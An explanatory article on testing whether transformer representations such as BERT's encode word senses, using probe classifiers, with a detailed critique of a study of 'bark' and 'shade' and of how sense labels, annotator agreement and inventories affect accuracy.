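# Testing transformer representations for word senses with simple classifiers: what the accuracy can and cannot show

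## Word senses, transformer vectors and the classifier test

A word sense is one of the meanings a word can have. "Bark" can mean the sound a dog makes or the outer covering of a tree, and readers can usually tell which is meant from the surrounding words. Language models learn to predict words from large amounts of text, and researchers want to know whether anything inside them corresponds to this distinction. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for each piece of text in its input. In a common test, researchers take the vectors a transformer computes for an ambiguous word, train a simple classifier to predict the word's sense from them, and count how often the classifier is right on sentences it wasn't trained on. They often take a high score as evidence that the model "encodes" word senses. How far the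 score supports that conclusion depends on the details of the test and on what "encodes" means.

### Homonyms and polysemes

Linguists sort ambiguous words by how closely their senses are related. A homonym, such as "bark", has unrelated meanings, while a polyseme, such as "shade", has related ones. "Shade" can mean shelter from the sun, a variety of a colour or a slight amount ("a shade too long"). In *Word Senses and WordNet*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "mouse", whose meaning as a device for moving a cursor grew out of its meaning as a small rodent.

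In *Shades of meaning*, a study of "bark" and "shade" in particular, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) treat the difference between homonyms and polysemes as a matter of degree. They draw on a psychological theory by Rodd (2020), which places each familiar meaning of a word at a point in a space of many dimensions. A homonym's points lie far apart and a polyseme's lie close together, but no particular distance separates the two categories. Some words, such as "port", have features of both.

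This matters for the test because the senses of "shade" are harder to separate than those of "bark", even for people. People easily agree on whether a given "bark" came from a dog or a tree, but dividing a word like "run" into distinct senses can take a team of lexicographers months, and the result is still partly a judgement. If a classifier does worse on a polyseme, the reason may be that the sense categories it has to reproduce are blurred.

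Writers also use the term "polysemy" differently. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, applies it to any word form with more than one sense, including "bank" (a financial institution or the edge of a river), which most linguists consider a standard example of a homonym.

### From text to vectors

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an identifying number. The number is only an address. As Svozil points out, token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The model uses the address to fetch a vector from a table that it learned during training, and every occurrence of the same token starts from the same row of that table. (An occurrence is one appearance of the word in one particular text.)

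Older systems such as word2vec stop at the table. Their vectors are static: "bark" has one vector whatever the sentence. Under one mathematical model of such systems, which Svozil illustrates with "bank", the single vector is roughly an average of hypothetical vectors for the separate senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs. For "bark" that would be

v(bark) ≈ p₁ · v(dog sound) + p₂ · v(tree covering), with p₁ + p₂ = 1.

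A static vector averages a word's uses across a whole body of text and carries no information about any one occurrence. A classifier given only this vector would have to make the same prediction every time, so its best option would be to always predict the most common sense.

A transformer adds information about each token's position and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines the vector at each position with information from other positions. After one layer, the vector for "bark" in "the dog's loud bark" can depend on "dog" and "loud". Each later layer repeats the operation on the updated vectors. The vector a layer computes for one occurrence of a word is called a contextual embedding because it depends on the surrounding text. Two occurrences of "bark" start from the same row of the table but can end up with quite different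 contextual embeddings.

Much of the early work on word senses in transformers used BERT, a model from the late 2010s. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes its two versions, one with 12 layers and one with 24. A single occurrence of "bark" has a contextual embedding at each layer, so a researcher has to decide which to test. In the larger version, each embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers.

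The direction in which a model processes text also affects what its vectors can contain. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that BERT is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Many other transformers work from left to right and predict each word from the ones before. In "The bark was covered in moss" and "The bark was loud enough to wake the baby", BERT's vectors for "bark" can differ because they can draw on "moss" and "loud". A left-to-right model computes its vectors at "bark" from only the first two words, so they are the same in both sentences. A classifier given only those vectors could not tell the two meanings apart, even if the model separated them a few words later.

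### The test in five steps

The classifier in this kind of test is called a probe. It is trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, while the model is left unchanged. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the model as a function f and its representation of an input x at layer l as f_l(x). The probe is a second function, g, which maps f_l(x) to a predicted property, here the sense of a word such as "bark".

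1. Collect occurrences of the word, for instance several hundred passages containing "bark" from a large collection of texts.
2. Label each occurrence with the sense that will count as correct.
3. Run each passage through the model and save the vector for "bark" from a chosen layer.
4. Train the probe on some of the occurrences, the training set, by giving it each vector together with its label.
5. Have the probe predict the senses of the remaining occurrences, the test set, from their vectors alone, and compare its answers with the labels.

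Accuracy is the share of test occurrences that the probe labels correctly, so 180 right out of 200 is 90%. Cevoli and colleagues followed these steps for "bark" and "shade", using BERT vectors and a Gaussian naive Bayes probe. Within each sense, this probe models each dimension of the vector as an independent bell curve. It then picks the most probable sense for each occurrence.

The test set has to be separate because a classifier could score perfectly on its own training data by storing every vector with its label. In *Using Bilingual Materials to Develop Word Sense Disambiguation Methods*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) note that Weiss tested a system of automatically derived rules on its training set in 1973, which makes it hard to know how well the system worked.

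In Belinkov's notation, a probe's performance depends on the model under study, f, but also on the classifier, g, and the labelled data. Changing the passages, the labels or the classifier can raise or lower the accuracy even though the model still computes the same vectors for any given passage.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

Word-sense disambiguation, the task of working out which sense a word has in a text, is much older than transformers. The survey *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Pal and Saha, 2015) dates research on it to the late 1940s and lists naive Bayes among the supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples. Early naive Bayes classifiers worked directly on words. They estimated how probable each neighbouring word was under each sense, combined those probabilities as if the words occurred independently, and chose the sense with the highest score.

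Gale and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories tested a word-sense classifier on six English nouns, including "sentence", "duty" and "drug". To get many labelled examples, they used the debates of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. They labelled "sentence" as judicial where the French text had "peine" and as grammatical where it had "phrase". They trained the classifier on 60 occurrences of each sense and tested it on 90 more. It used the 50 words on either side of the noun and ignored their order. It chose correctly between two senses about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As few as three training examples were enough for 75% accuracy.

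Some of the clues were quite specific to the source. The word "countervailing" appeared 50 times in the passages around the 60 training examples of "duty" in the sense of a tax. The classifier still did better than chance when the researchers gave it only ten words, taken at a distance of up to 10,000 words from the noun. They suspected that this was due to the structure of the discourse and might depend on how long a debate lasts. In the journal article *A method for disambiguating word senses in a large corpus*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) report 92% accuracy on two very distinct senses of a noun and say that they designed the method for senses that usually go with different topics.

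This early result matters for every later test with model vectors. If two senses belong to different topics, an unordered collection of nearby words is often enough to separate them, so a probe would also score well on vectors that recorded little more than which words were nearby.

By 2018 researchers were using the same task to examine the vectors themselves. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a model that produces contextual embeddings with an LSTM, an older type of network than the transformer. To see what ELMo's vectors contained, the researchers computed vectors for the words in SemCor, a collection of texts that annotators had labelled with senses from the electronic dictionary WordNet, and averaged the vectors for each sense to get its centroid. They then assigned each new occurrence of a word the sense with the nearest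 centroid. They measured F1, which equals accuracy when a system gives exactly one answer for every item. Vectors from ELMo's second layer scored 69.0 and those from its first layer 67.4, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the sense that WordNet lists first.

The margin over WordNet's first sense is about three points, which is small for a method that uses the whole sentence. Peters and colleagues also fell back on WordNet's first sense for words missing from the training data, so part of each score does not come from the vectors. Their examples are more striking than the totals. In GloVe, a static system, the nearest neighbours of "play" included "game", "played" and "football". With ELMo, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a sentence about baseball was another sporting "play", and in one about Broadway, it was a theatrical one. Coenen and colleagues repeated the nearest-centroid procedure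 with BERT the following year and got a somewhat higher score.

Cevoli and colleagues in a sense revived the 1992 approach when they used Gaussian naive Bayes. Their classifier makes the same independence assumption, but its evidence is the dimensions of a vector that a transformer computed from the words around "bark", rather than the words themselves.

### Three claims about encoding

A statement like "BERT encodes word senses" can mean at least three things: that the sense can be decoded from the vectors, that it can be decoded easily, and that the model uses it. Probe accuracy has different implications for each.

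A sense is decodable if a stated kind of classifier can recover it from the vectors. High accuracy is fairly direct evidence of this, as long as the test occurrences are really new and the score is well above what the classifier could get by always naming the most common sense. A poor score is harder to interpret. Belinkov quotes studies that took low classifier performance to mean that a property is absent from the representation, or at least not present in a usable form. But another classifier, or the same one trained on more examples, might have found it.

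Showing that word senses can be decoded from a model's vectors also establishes little. The two senses of "duty" could be decoded from the raw text of parliamentary debates without a language model, and vectors computed from a text can retain the same clues. Belinkov cites studies in which probes recovered a significant amount of information from models with randomised weights.

Calling a sense easily decodable requires a standard of ease. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a common one, that easily accessible information should be decodable by a linear classifier, which compares weighted sums of the vector's dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) makes this standard more informative by comparing two probes trained on the same vectors, one linear and one a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries between classes. If the linear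 probe does about as well as the network, the property is available in a simple form. If only the network succeeds, the information is present but harder to extract. That study tested for a word's base form and its inflection ("walked" as the past tense of "walk"), but the same comparison is possible for senses.

Researchers have disagreed about how complex a probe should be. According to Belinkov, Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors hold, while others favoured simple probes. Much of this looks like a disagreement about which claim to test. A powerful probe is suited to testing whether a sense can be decoded at all, and a simple one to testing whether it can be decoded easily. Gaussian naive Bayes is a simple classifier, so a high score from it is some evidence that the sense is easy to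 decode, but a low score could mean either that the sense is missing or that it is stored in a form this classifier cannot use.

High probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the sense when it predicts words. Belinkov explains that researchers first train the model on its own task and then train the probe separately on the vectors, so the probe's success does not show whether the same information plays a part in the model's predictions. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, also distinguish between information that is available in a representation and information that has a causal role. They cite work in which probes recovered the correct answer from inside models whose output was wrong. To show that a model uses the information, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the vectors and see whether the predictions change. For example,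 Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, moved a word's vector from one sentence into another and measured how far the model's predictions shifted.

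## One study from start to finish: "bark" and "shade" in BERT

Cevoli, Watkins, Gao and Rastle published their study of "bark" and "shade" in April 2023 to examine the assumption, made in Rodd's theory and others like it, that a homonym's meanings lie farther apart in the mind than a polyseme's. The researchers thought nobody had properly tested this assumption or explained how such an arrangement could arise. BERT had learned only from text, so they could use it to find out whether text alone could produce the arrangement. Cevoli's doctoral thesis, *What can we learn about language from artificial intelligence?* (2022), addresses the same question in its fourth chapter.

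The study has two parts, called simulations. The first covers 641 words that psychologists had already classed as homonymous, polysemous or unambiguous. The researchers computed a BERT vector for each of about 2.6 million occurrences of these words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. They then measured the spread of each word's vectors as the average cosine distance between pairs, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Ambiguous words had more widely spread vectors than unambiguous ones. Polysemes seemed even more spread out than homonyms, contrary to the theory's prediction, but the researchers drew no strong conclusion from this because polysemes differ so much from one another. They also noted that spread alone does not show that distant vectors have different meanings. The second simulation addresses that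 gap with two words.

### Passages, vectors and labels

The researchers drew 500 passages at random from the corpus for each word. They built each passage from whole sentences, starting with the one that contained the word and adding a sentence on either side as long as this brought the total closer to 100 words. In the first simulation, passages made this way averaged almost exactly 100 words, with a standard deviation of 16. They therefore gave BERT far more context than a short sentence like "The bark was loud" would.

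They ran the passages through the larger version of BERT and saved the vector for "bark" or "shade" from the last of its 24 layers. This version has 336 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to *Probing visualizations of neural word embeddings for lexicographic use*, a presentation on plotting dictionary examples that uses the same model.

Labelling the passages was harder, especially for "shade", because dictionaries disagree about where one sense ends and the next begins. Cevoli and colleagues note that three dictionaries give the verb "make" 7, 24 and 35 meanings, and they doubt that students or members of the public would separate senses any better.

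So they had Google Translate put every passage into Italian and took the Italian word for "bark" or "shade" as the label. They chose Italian because research at the time rated Google Translate's translations from English as best in that language. Italian uses different words for the two kinds of bark. Tree bark is "corteccia", and a dog's bark came out as "abbaio" or "latrato". Gale and colleagues had used French in the same way in 1992, except that here software produced the translations.

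The translations gave three labels for "bark" and 16 for "shade". The researchers merged Italian words that meant the same thing in English. Merging "abbaio" and "latrato" left two labels for "bark". For "shade", they merged "un po'" with "leggermente" (both "a little") and "proteggere" with "riparare" (both "to protect from sun"), which left 14.

Translation software can get the sense of "bark" wrong. *DIBIMT* (2025), a benchmark for ambiguous words in machine translation, gives the example "Bark the roof of a hut", where the verb means to cover. An early version of ChatGPT translated it into Italian that literally means peeling the bark. To check their own labels, Cevoli and colleagues asked three British English speakers, who did not know the purpose of the study, to choose the meaning of the word in every passage. The raters could pick one of the labels, translated back into English,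 or answer "other". For "bark", the reliability coefficient between the translations and the raters averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cevoli and colleagues judged agreement satisfactory for both words.

The raters could correct the label for an individual passage, but the list of 14 senses came from Google Translate's choice of Italian words, with two mergers by the researchers.

### Similarity within and between senses

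Before training any classifier, the researchers plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep similar points together. The vectors for "bark" formed two groups, one for dogs and one for trees. Those for "shade" formed several groups with no clear boundaries between them. Because t-SNE can place distant points side by side or pull close points apart, the researchers drew lines on the plot linking each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space. Few lines crossed between the two groups for "bark", while many connected the groups for "shade".

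They also compared the cosine similarity of pairs of occurrences that shared a translation label with that of pairs that did not.

| Word | Average similarity, same sense | Average similarity, different senses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| bark | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| shade | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The pattern matches the theory's prediction, with a wider gap for the homonym. But the gaps are small compared with the similarities themselves. On average, two vectors for "bark" are nearly as similar when one is a dog's and the other a tree's as when both are a dog's. The reported test statistic for the overall difference is huge (t = −186), partly because there are so many pairs. Five hundred occurrences make 124,750 pairs, and since each occurrence belongs to 499 of them, the pairs are not independent evidence.

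A classifier can be accurate even when the average gap in cosine similarity is small. Cosine similarity combines all 1,024 dimensions, and a classifier can use differences in some of them that hardly affect the overall similarity.

### The classifier's accuracy

The classifier was GaussianNB, the version of Gaussian naive Bayes in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. For each word, the researchers trained it on a randomly chosen half of the vectors and tested it on the other half. They made this split once, with the random seed set to 0. (A seed is a number that makes a random choice repeatable, so anyone who uses the same data and the same seed gets the same two halves.)

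With the translation labels, accuracy was 94% for "bark" and 74% for "shade". The authors noted that if Google Translate relied on technology similar to BERT, the labels and the vectors might agree because similar systems had produced both. They therefore repeated the test with human labels, keeping a passage only if at least two of the three raters had chosen the same meaning from the list. This left 499 passages for "bark" and 465 for "shade", and accuracy rose to 98% and 84%.

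| Word | Labels | Senses | Passages | Accuracy | Approximate errors in the test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bark | Italian translation | 2 | 500 | 94% | 15 of 250 |
| bark | human majority | 2 | 499 | 98% | 5 of 250 |
| shade | Italian translation | 14 | 500 | 74% | 65 of 250 |
| shade | human majority | 14 | 465 | 84% | 37 of 233 |

The second test largely removes the worry about circularity for "bark", because the two categories are the ones any English speaker would name. It does so less for "shade", because the raters had to use categories supplied by the translation software. The ten-point rise for "shade" between the first test and the second could come from more accurate labels, from leaving out 35 passages without a majority meaning, or from both.

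The difference in scores between "bark" and "shade" can't establish a general difference between homonyms and polysemes. The classifier chose between two labels for "bark" and among 14 for "shade", so random guessing would be right half the time for "bark" and about 7% of the time for "shade". It also had about 125 training examples per sense for "bark", on average, and only about 18 for "shade". A homonym with 14 unrelated meanings might have been difficult too. With only one word of each kind, the study also can't separate the effect of polysemy from other peculiarities of "shade".

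### What the authors concluded

Cevoli and colleagues concluded that BERT's vectors have the structure that psychologists such as Rodd had described, with well-separated clusters for "bark" and overlapping ones for "shade". As far as they knew, they were the first to show that the distinction between homonymy and polysemy appears in the geometry of such vectors. They argue that if BERT can learn this arrangement from patterns in text, with no experience of dogs or trees, a person might also learn it from reading, without any deeper analysis. They think it unlikely that people use only this kind of information.

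This argument is about what text makes possible, and two words and a working classifier are reasonable evidence for it. They are weaker evidence that BERT's arrangement resembles the one in people's minds, because the study did not measure anyone's mental representations. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024) reviews experiments that compared the two more directly. In English, vectors from BERT-type models accounted for some, but not all, of the variation in people's judgements of how similar or related two uses of a word are. The paper also cites work suggesting that human word meanings may fall into sharper categories than a model's vectors do.

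The study's second conclusion is that ambiguity may be less of a challenge for readers than psychologists have assumed. Psychologists often write test sentences that hide the intended meaning for as long as possible. In one from 1988, readers learn that an exhausted boxer is a dog only when they reach the word "leash". Ordinary passages seem much more helpful, since a simple classifier could usually recover the sense from vectors that BERT had computed from about 100 words. This conclusion is plausible, and it fits the 1992 result that an unordered set of nearby words can often separate two senses. If ordinary passages are this helpful, they may also account for much of the 98% accuracy.

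Cevoli and colleagues also asked whether words have stable meanings at all. In a 2006 experiment, people listened to a story about a singing peanut that had fallen in love. By the end, their brain responses suggested that "salted" was harder to process than "in love" as a description of the peanut. When Cevoli and colleagues gave BERT the same story up to "The peanut was", its top predictions included "singing", "talking" and "dancing". They left open whether a theory in which context alone determines meaning could explain human understanding.

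The paper's boldest claim is that BERT's vectors support "highly-accurate classification along the finest shades of meaning visible to a lexicographer". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. No lexicographer took part, and the paper's description of the method includes the caveat that translation may miss distinctions a lexicographer would see. The classifier also got about one in six uses of "shade" wrong with the human labels and one in four with the translations. The paper's defence is that the human raters did not always agree either, which is fair, but their disagreement is a reason to doubt that the labels capture very fine distinctions.

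A test of the stronger claim would need senses defined by dictionary-makers. In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) tested several models of BERT's general type on senses from WordNet and the Oxford Dictionary of English. Two years after the "bark" study, they still described it as uncertain how well such models separate senses by themselves. Discovering a word's senses without labels is a different problem from predicting supplied labels, and it is also unsolved, according to the title of *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026).

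### Questions about the reported accuracy

Cevoli and colleagues report one accuracy for each word and set of labels. The interpretation of those four numbers depends on the following questions, but the article does not include the figures needed to answer them.

- How often did each sense occur, and how accurate would a program be if it always gave the commonest one? The authors refer readers to two supplementary tables on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials. They describe one as showing how passages were distributed across the groups of words in the first simulation and the other as listing the sense labels. Neither description mentions a count for each sense of "bark" or "shade".
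- What was the recall for each sense, meaning the share of its occurrences that the classifier labelled correctly? The authors coloured only the nine most frequent translations of "shade" in their plot. Did the classifier ever recognise the rarer ones?
- How much would the accuracy change with a different random split? The authors give 99% confidence intervals for the cosine similarities but none for the accuracies.
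- Did passages from the same document end up in both the training half and the test half?
- Would vectors from another layer have given a higher or lower score? The authors tested only the last one, whereas Scott and colleagues, as *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports, found senses most distinct in the middle layers of three left-to-right models.
- How would a different classifier have done with the same vectors and the same split, and would "shade" still have come out so far behind "bark"?

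## Choosing the sense labels

A classifier's accuracy depends partly on which senses the researcher chooses to distinguish and on who or what assigns a sense to each occurrence. When Cevoli and colleagues replaced their translation labels with human ones, accuracy rose by four points for "bark" and ten for "shade", although BERT computed its vectors in the same way both times.

### Dictionary senses and Wikipedia links

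SemCor, which Peters and colleagues used to test ELMo, is the best-known source of ready-made labels. Lexicographers at Princeton assigned a WordNet sense to each noun, verb, adjective and adverb in a collection of texts, as Kilgarriff describes in *I don't believe in word senses* (2008, first published in 1997). SemCor has 226,036 labels, according to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026).

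The Princeton team labeled SemCor more than twenty years before BERT, so the labels can't contain errors copied from a transformer. They also cover running text, so each sense appears roughly as often as it does in ordinary writing. For this reason, *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* builds its test set from SemCor instead of using the usual test sets, which contain too many highly ambiguous words.

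SemCor's main drawback for probing a single word is that it has few examples of each sense. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, combined SemCor with five standard test sets to find extra sentences for twenty ambiguous nouns. Only seven nouns had enough, with between 13 and 48 occurrences each. WordNet's sense distinctions can also be very fine. It lists eight senses of the noun "star", including two for celestial bodies that differ in whether they are visible from Earth at night.

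Some of the labels are doubtful too. Philippov and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, relabel all of SemCor. Each chose a different sense from the original about 21% or 22% of the time, and about 30% of the time for verbs. Nobody checked which label was right in each case, so these figures measure disagreement rather than error. The researchers then retrained three older disambiguation systems on GPT-5.5's labels, changing nothing else. All three improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points on a test set that people had labelled years earlier, so the new labels were probably better on the whole.

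Loureiro and colleagues built the CoarseWSD-20 dataset from Wikipedia. When a Wikipedia editor links the word "bank" to the page on financial institutions, the link serves as a sense label. Two experts chose twenty nouns with two to five senses each and discarded senses that people could not easily tell apart. The dataset has far more examples than SemCor, averaging 1,160 training and 510 test sentences per word. To check the labels, four annotators chose the sense in 50 sentences for each word. Their choices matched the links at least 96% of the time for eighteen words, but only 90% for "bass" and 86% for "club".

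Human accuracy is high partly because the experts had removed the difficult senses. Many of the remaining senses are also names. "Apple" is either a company or a fruit, "java" can be a programming language, and one "seal" is a musician. A probe can do well on senses from such different subjects without showing much about finer distinctions. The words are also all nouns. Their linked occurrences aren't a random sample of their uses, because editors add links where a reader might want another page.

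### How often annotators agree

If trained annotators can't agree on a label, a probe's failure to predict it is weak evidence about the vectors. Philippov and colleagues measured agreement among three professional lexicographers, who independently labeled 363 word occurrences from a standard test set. All three chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the occurrences. When the researchers merged closely related senses and rescored the same answers, full agreement rose to 63.1%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

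The lexicographers disagreed, for example, about whether "say" in a newspaper report quoting a scientist meant uttering something aloud or stating an opinion, which are separate senses in WordNet. One pointed out that the quotation might have come from something written. The text doesn't show whether it did, and few readers would care.

These figures come from unusually hard cases. The researchers started with 4,917 occurrences and sent the lexicographers only those where the answers from at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 contradicted the existing label. Agreement on ordinary text can be much higher, even with a detailed inventory. *Persian-WSD-Corpus* (2021) describes a collection labelled with senses from FarsNet, a Persian counterpart of WordNet. Two annotators labelled three documents and discussed their conflicts with a linguist before labelling the rest. They agreed 90.3% of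 the time in this first stage.

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Philippov and colleagues | WordNet senses, 363 hard cases | all three agreed on 35.5%, kappa 0.54 |
| Philippov and colleagues | the same answers with related senses merged | all three agreed on 63.1%, kappa 0.74 |
| *Persian-WSD-Corpus* | FarsNet senses, three documents | two annotators agreed on 90.3%, kappa 0.83 |
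| Loureiro and colleagues | Wikipedia senses of twenty nouns | one annotator per word matched 86% to 100% of the links |

Loureiro and colleagues also cite two older estimates that people using inventories like WordNet score about 80% on fine distinctions and 90% on coarse ones. A probe that scored 95% on fine WordNet senses would therefore need further checking, because it might have learned one annotator's habits.

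Raters also need to read the same text that the model receives. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", the word "study" could mean an investigation or the document describing it. The lexicographers chose the document because the next sentence called it "the report". A model given only the first sentence would not have that evidence. Cevoli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their raters about the same passages they gave BERT.

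### Labels from translations

Using translations as sense labels avoids the need for special annotation and doesn't depend on one dictionary's list of senses. Translations work best as labels for homonyms. McCrae, Fransen and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an Integrative Approach for Making Sense Distinctions*, review evidence for the "One Homonym per Translation" hypothesis, which holds that unrelated meanings of a word normally have different translations. The hypothesis fits "bark" well, but another language may divide the related senses of a polyseme like "shade" in different places, or not at all. Cevoli and colleagues acknowledged this and compared it to using a different dictionary.

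The choice of translator also matters, because translation software makes mistakes. Verbs seem to be especially hard. In *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), an English-to-Italian system translated ambiguous verbs correctly in only 15% of the scored cases, and a version trained with information about senses reached 18%. The benchmark is deliberately hard and these were small research systems, so Google Translate's error rate on ordinary passages was surely much lower. But the labels for "shade" included a verb sense, "to protect from sun", and any mistranslations of it would have put wrong labels in the test.

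### Labels from a language model

A newer option is to ask a large language model for the labels. Kaše, Lang and Pavlas did this in *Embedded in the Labyrinth* (2025) for the Latin word "labyrinthus", which can refer to the maze in the Cretan myth, a real building or cave, a state of confusion, something scientifically complex, or part of the inner ear. They had Meta's Llama 4 Scout assign each occurrence to one of these five senses or to a sixth category for unclear cases, then trained classifiers to predict its labels from the vectors of other transformers.

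Kaše and colleagues' best classifier had an average macro-F1 of 0.68, a measure that gives every sense equal weight, however rare. The anatomical sense was the easiest to recognise. The classifiers more often confused the mythical and literal senses with the two metaphorical ones. Kaše and colleagues acknowledged a risk of "circular validation", since they had used language models both to define the categories and to test them, and they labelled 100 occurrences by hand as a check. They report high agreement between human and machine labels but give no overall figure.

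The prompt listed typical cue words for several categories, such as "error" and "confusio" for confusion or "auris" and "cochlea" for anatomy. If Llama followed those hints, its labels depend partly on whether those cue words appear nearby, and a classifier can learn that rule without representing what "labyrinthus" means. Llama also missed some contexts that an expert would recognise at once, including alchemical passages that mention Paracelsus.

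Language models have since become reasonable annotators for coarse senses. On the hard cases that Philippov and colleagues kept, the average kappa between a lexicographer and one of three leading models was 0.81 with merged senses, about the same as between two lexicographers. With fine WordNet senses, it was 0.55, slightly lower than the 0.60 between two lexicographers. Labelling all of SemCor with GPT-5.5 cost $866.

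However, a second model is not an independent check on the first. The three models agreed with one another far more (0.93 with merged senses) than with any human, which Philippov and colleagues attribute to shared biases. In one sentence about a "negotiation text", all three models chose the discussion sense, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. A study that uses one language model to label data for a probe of another should therefore have people check a random sample of the labels and report how often they disagreed with the model.

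### Two senses and fourteen senses

Adjusting for chance does not make the scores for two senses of "bark" and 14 of "shade" comparable, because the number of senses a word has is a poor guide to how hard they are to tell apart. Loureiro and colleagues found almost no correlation between number of senses and difficulty in CoarseWSD-20. When they assigned each occurrence to the sense with the nearest average vector, the larger version of BERT scored 98.5% on "mole", which has five senses, including an animal, a spy and a sauce. It scored 85.1% on "club", which has only three senses but was also harder for people.

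How finely the inventory divides a word's meanings matters more, because merging senses can raise a probe's accuracy on the same answers but never lower it. Suppose a probe labels 84 of 100 occurrences of "shade" correctly, and 10 of its 16 errors confuse shelter from the sun with a dark area. If the researcher merges those two senses, accuracy rises to 94%, though the probe's answers haven't changed.

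Philippov and colleagues measured how much of such a rise would come from merging any senses, related or not. On the hard cases, merging related senses raised the accuracy of three leading models from about 66% to 87%. They then merged senses at random 1,000 times, in groups of the same sizes. The random mergers raised accuracy by nine or ten points on average, roughly half as much as merging related senses did. The rest of the rise came from merging the particular senses that the models tended to confuse.

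A fairer comparison of "bark" and "shade" would use two senses of "shade" at a time, say colour and shelter, with as many training examples as for the two senses of "bark". If the classifier still did worse on most of these pairs than on "bark", that would be better evidence that the senses of "shade" are closer together.

### Are there separate senses to find?

Some lexicographers have a more basic objection. Kilgarriff argues that the basic facts about a word are citations, which are examples of the word in use. A lexicographer groups citations that seem alike, and the number of groups depends on what the dictionary is for. In his view, "word senses exist only relative to a task".

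Kilgarriff considers tests that linguists use to find out whether a word really has two senses. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both brought a fish or that both brought a weapon, but not one of each, so "pike" is ambiguous. People's intuitions are unclear about whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" can mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food, so the result of the test is unclear too. Kilgarriff found "beans" by looking for words that four dictionaries for learners of English had divided into senses differently. The test seems to work mainly for words whose ambiguity was already clear without it.

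Similarity ratings give this objection some support. Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, wrote short sentences for 28 nouns, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief" and "The newspaper got wet from the rain". They asked people to rate how similar the noun's meaning was in each pair of sentences, using a slider scored from 0 to 1. For polysemes, the average rating was 0.89 when both sentences used the same sense and 0.73 when they used different senses. For different meanings of a homonym, it was 0.17. Ratings also varied considerably among polysemes, so treating all pairs of related senses as equally distinct would lose information.

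Graded ratings like these can replace sense labels. They don't force a rater to choose between "organisation" and "physical object" when the difference is slight. But they apply to pairs of occurrences, so a Gaussian naive Bayes probe cannot learn from them directly. Haber and Poesio instead compared them with the cosine similarity of the vectors and found a correlation of 0.69 for the larger version of BERT. Agreement among the raters was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered relatively high for a continuous scale. DeLong, Trott and Kutas (2022) also collected similarity ratings in *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words*. They argue that dictionaries, which often group senses by a word's history, do not show how speakers understand them. Few people would guess, for example, that a "panel" in a door and a "panel" of experts share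 an origin.

The usual reply is that coarse distinctions are stable even if fine ones are not. McCrae and colleagues conclude that formal definitions, psychological experiments, patterns of word use and translations all separate homonyms with high accuracy. Merging related senses removed the disagreement in 43% of the hard cases on which the three lexicographers had not all agreed. It raised agreement (kappa) by 0.20, compared with an average of 0.09 for random mergers.

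This reply is convincing for "bark" but less so for "shade". Even with merged senses, the lexicographers disagreed on more than a third of the hard cases. There is also no single coarse inventory. Philippov and colleagues compared six ways of merging WordNet's senses against the divisions in five professional dictionaries, and agreement ranged from 41% to 77%. Clear-cut cases like "bark" are also the minority. DeLong and colleagues cite an estimate that 84% of English words are polysemes and 7% are homonyms.

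A high score cannot settle the dispute, because a classifier can be accurate where there are no natural divisions. A classifier given thermometer readings could sort days into "warm" and "cold" almost perfectly, although temperature is continuous. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that transformers fit neither side neatly, because they combine a standing meaning for each word with one that varies with context. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* reports that no unsupervised method for finding senses did better on SemCor than treating every word as having a single sense. That baseline is strong when one sense is often much more common than the others, but the result is still a reason to describe a probe's accuracy as accuracy on a particular sense inventory.

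### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose a probe finds the true sense of "bark" 98% of the time, but 4% of the labels are wrong at random. The score counts the probe as correct when it and the label are both right. With only two senses, it also counts the probe as correct when both are wrong, because they must then give the same wrong answer:

0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.9416, or about 94%.

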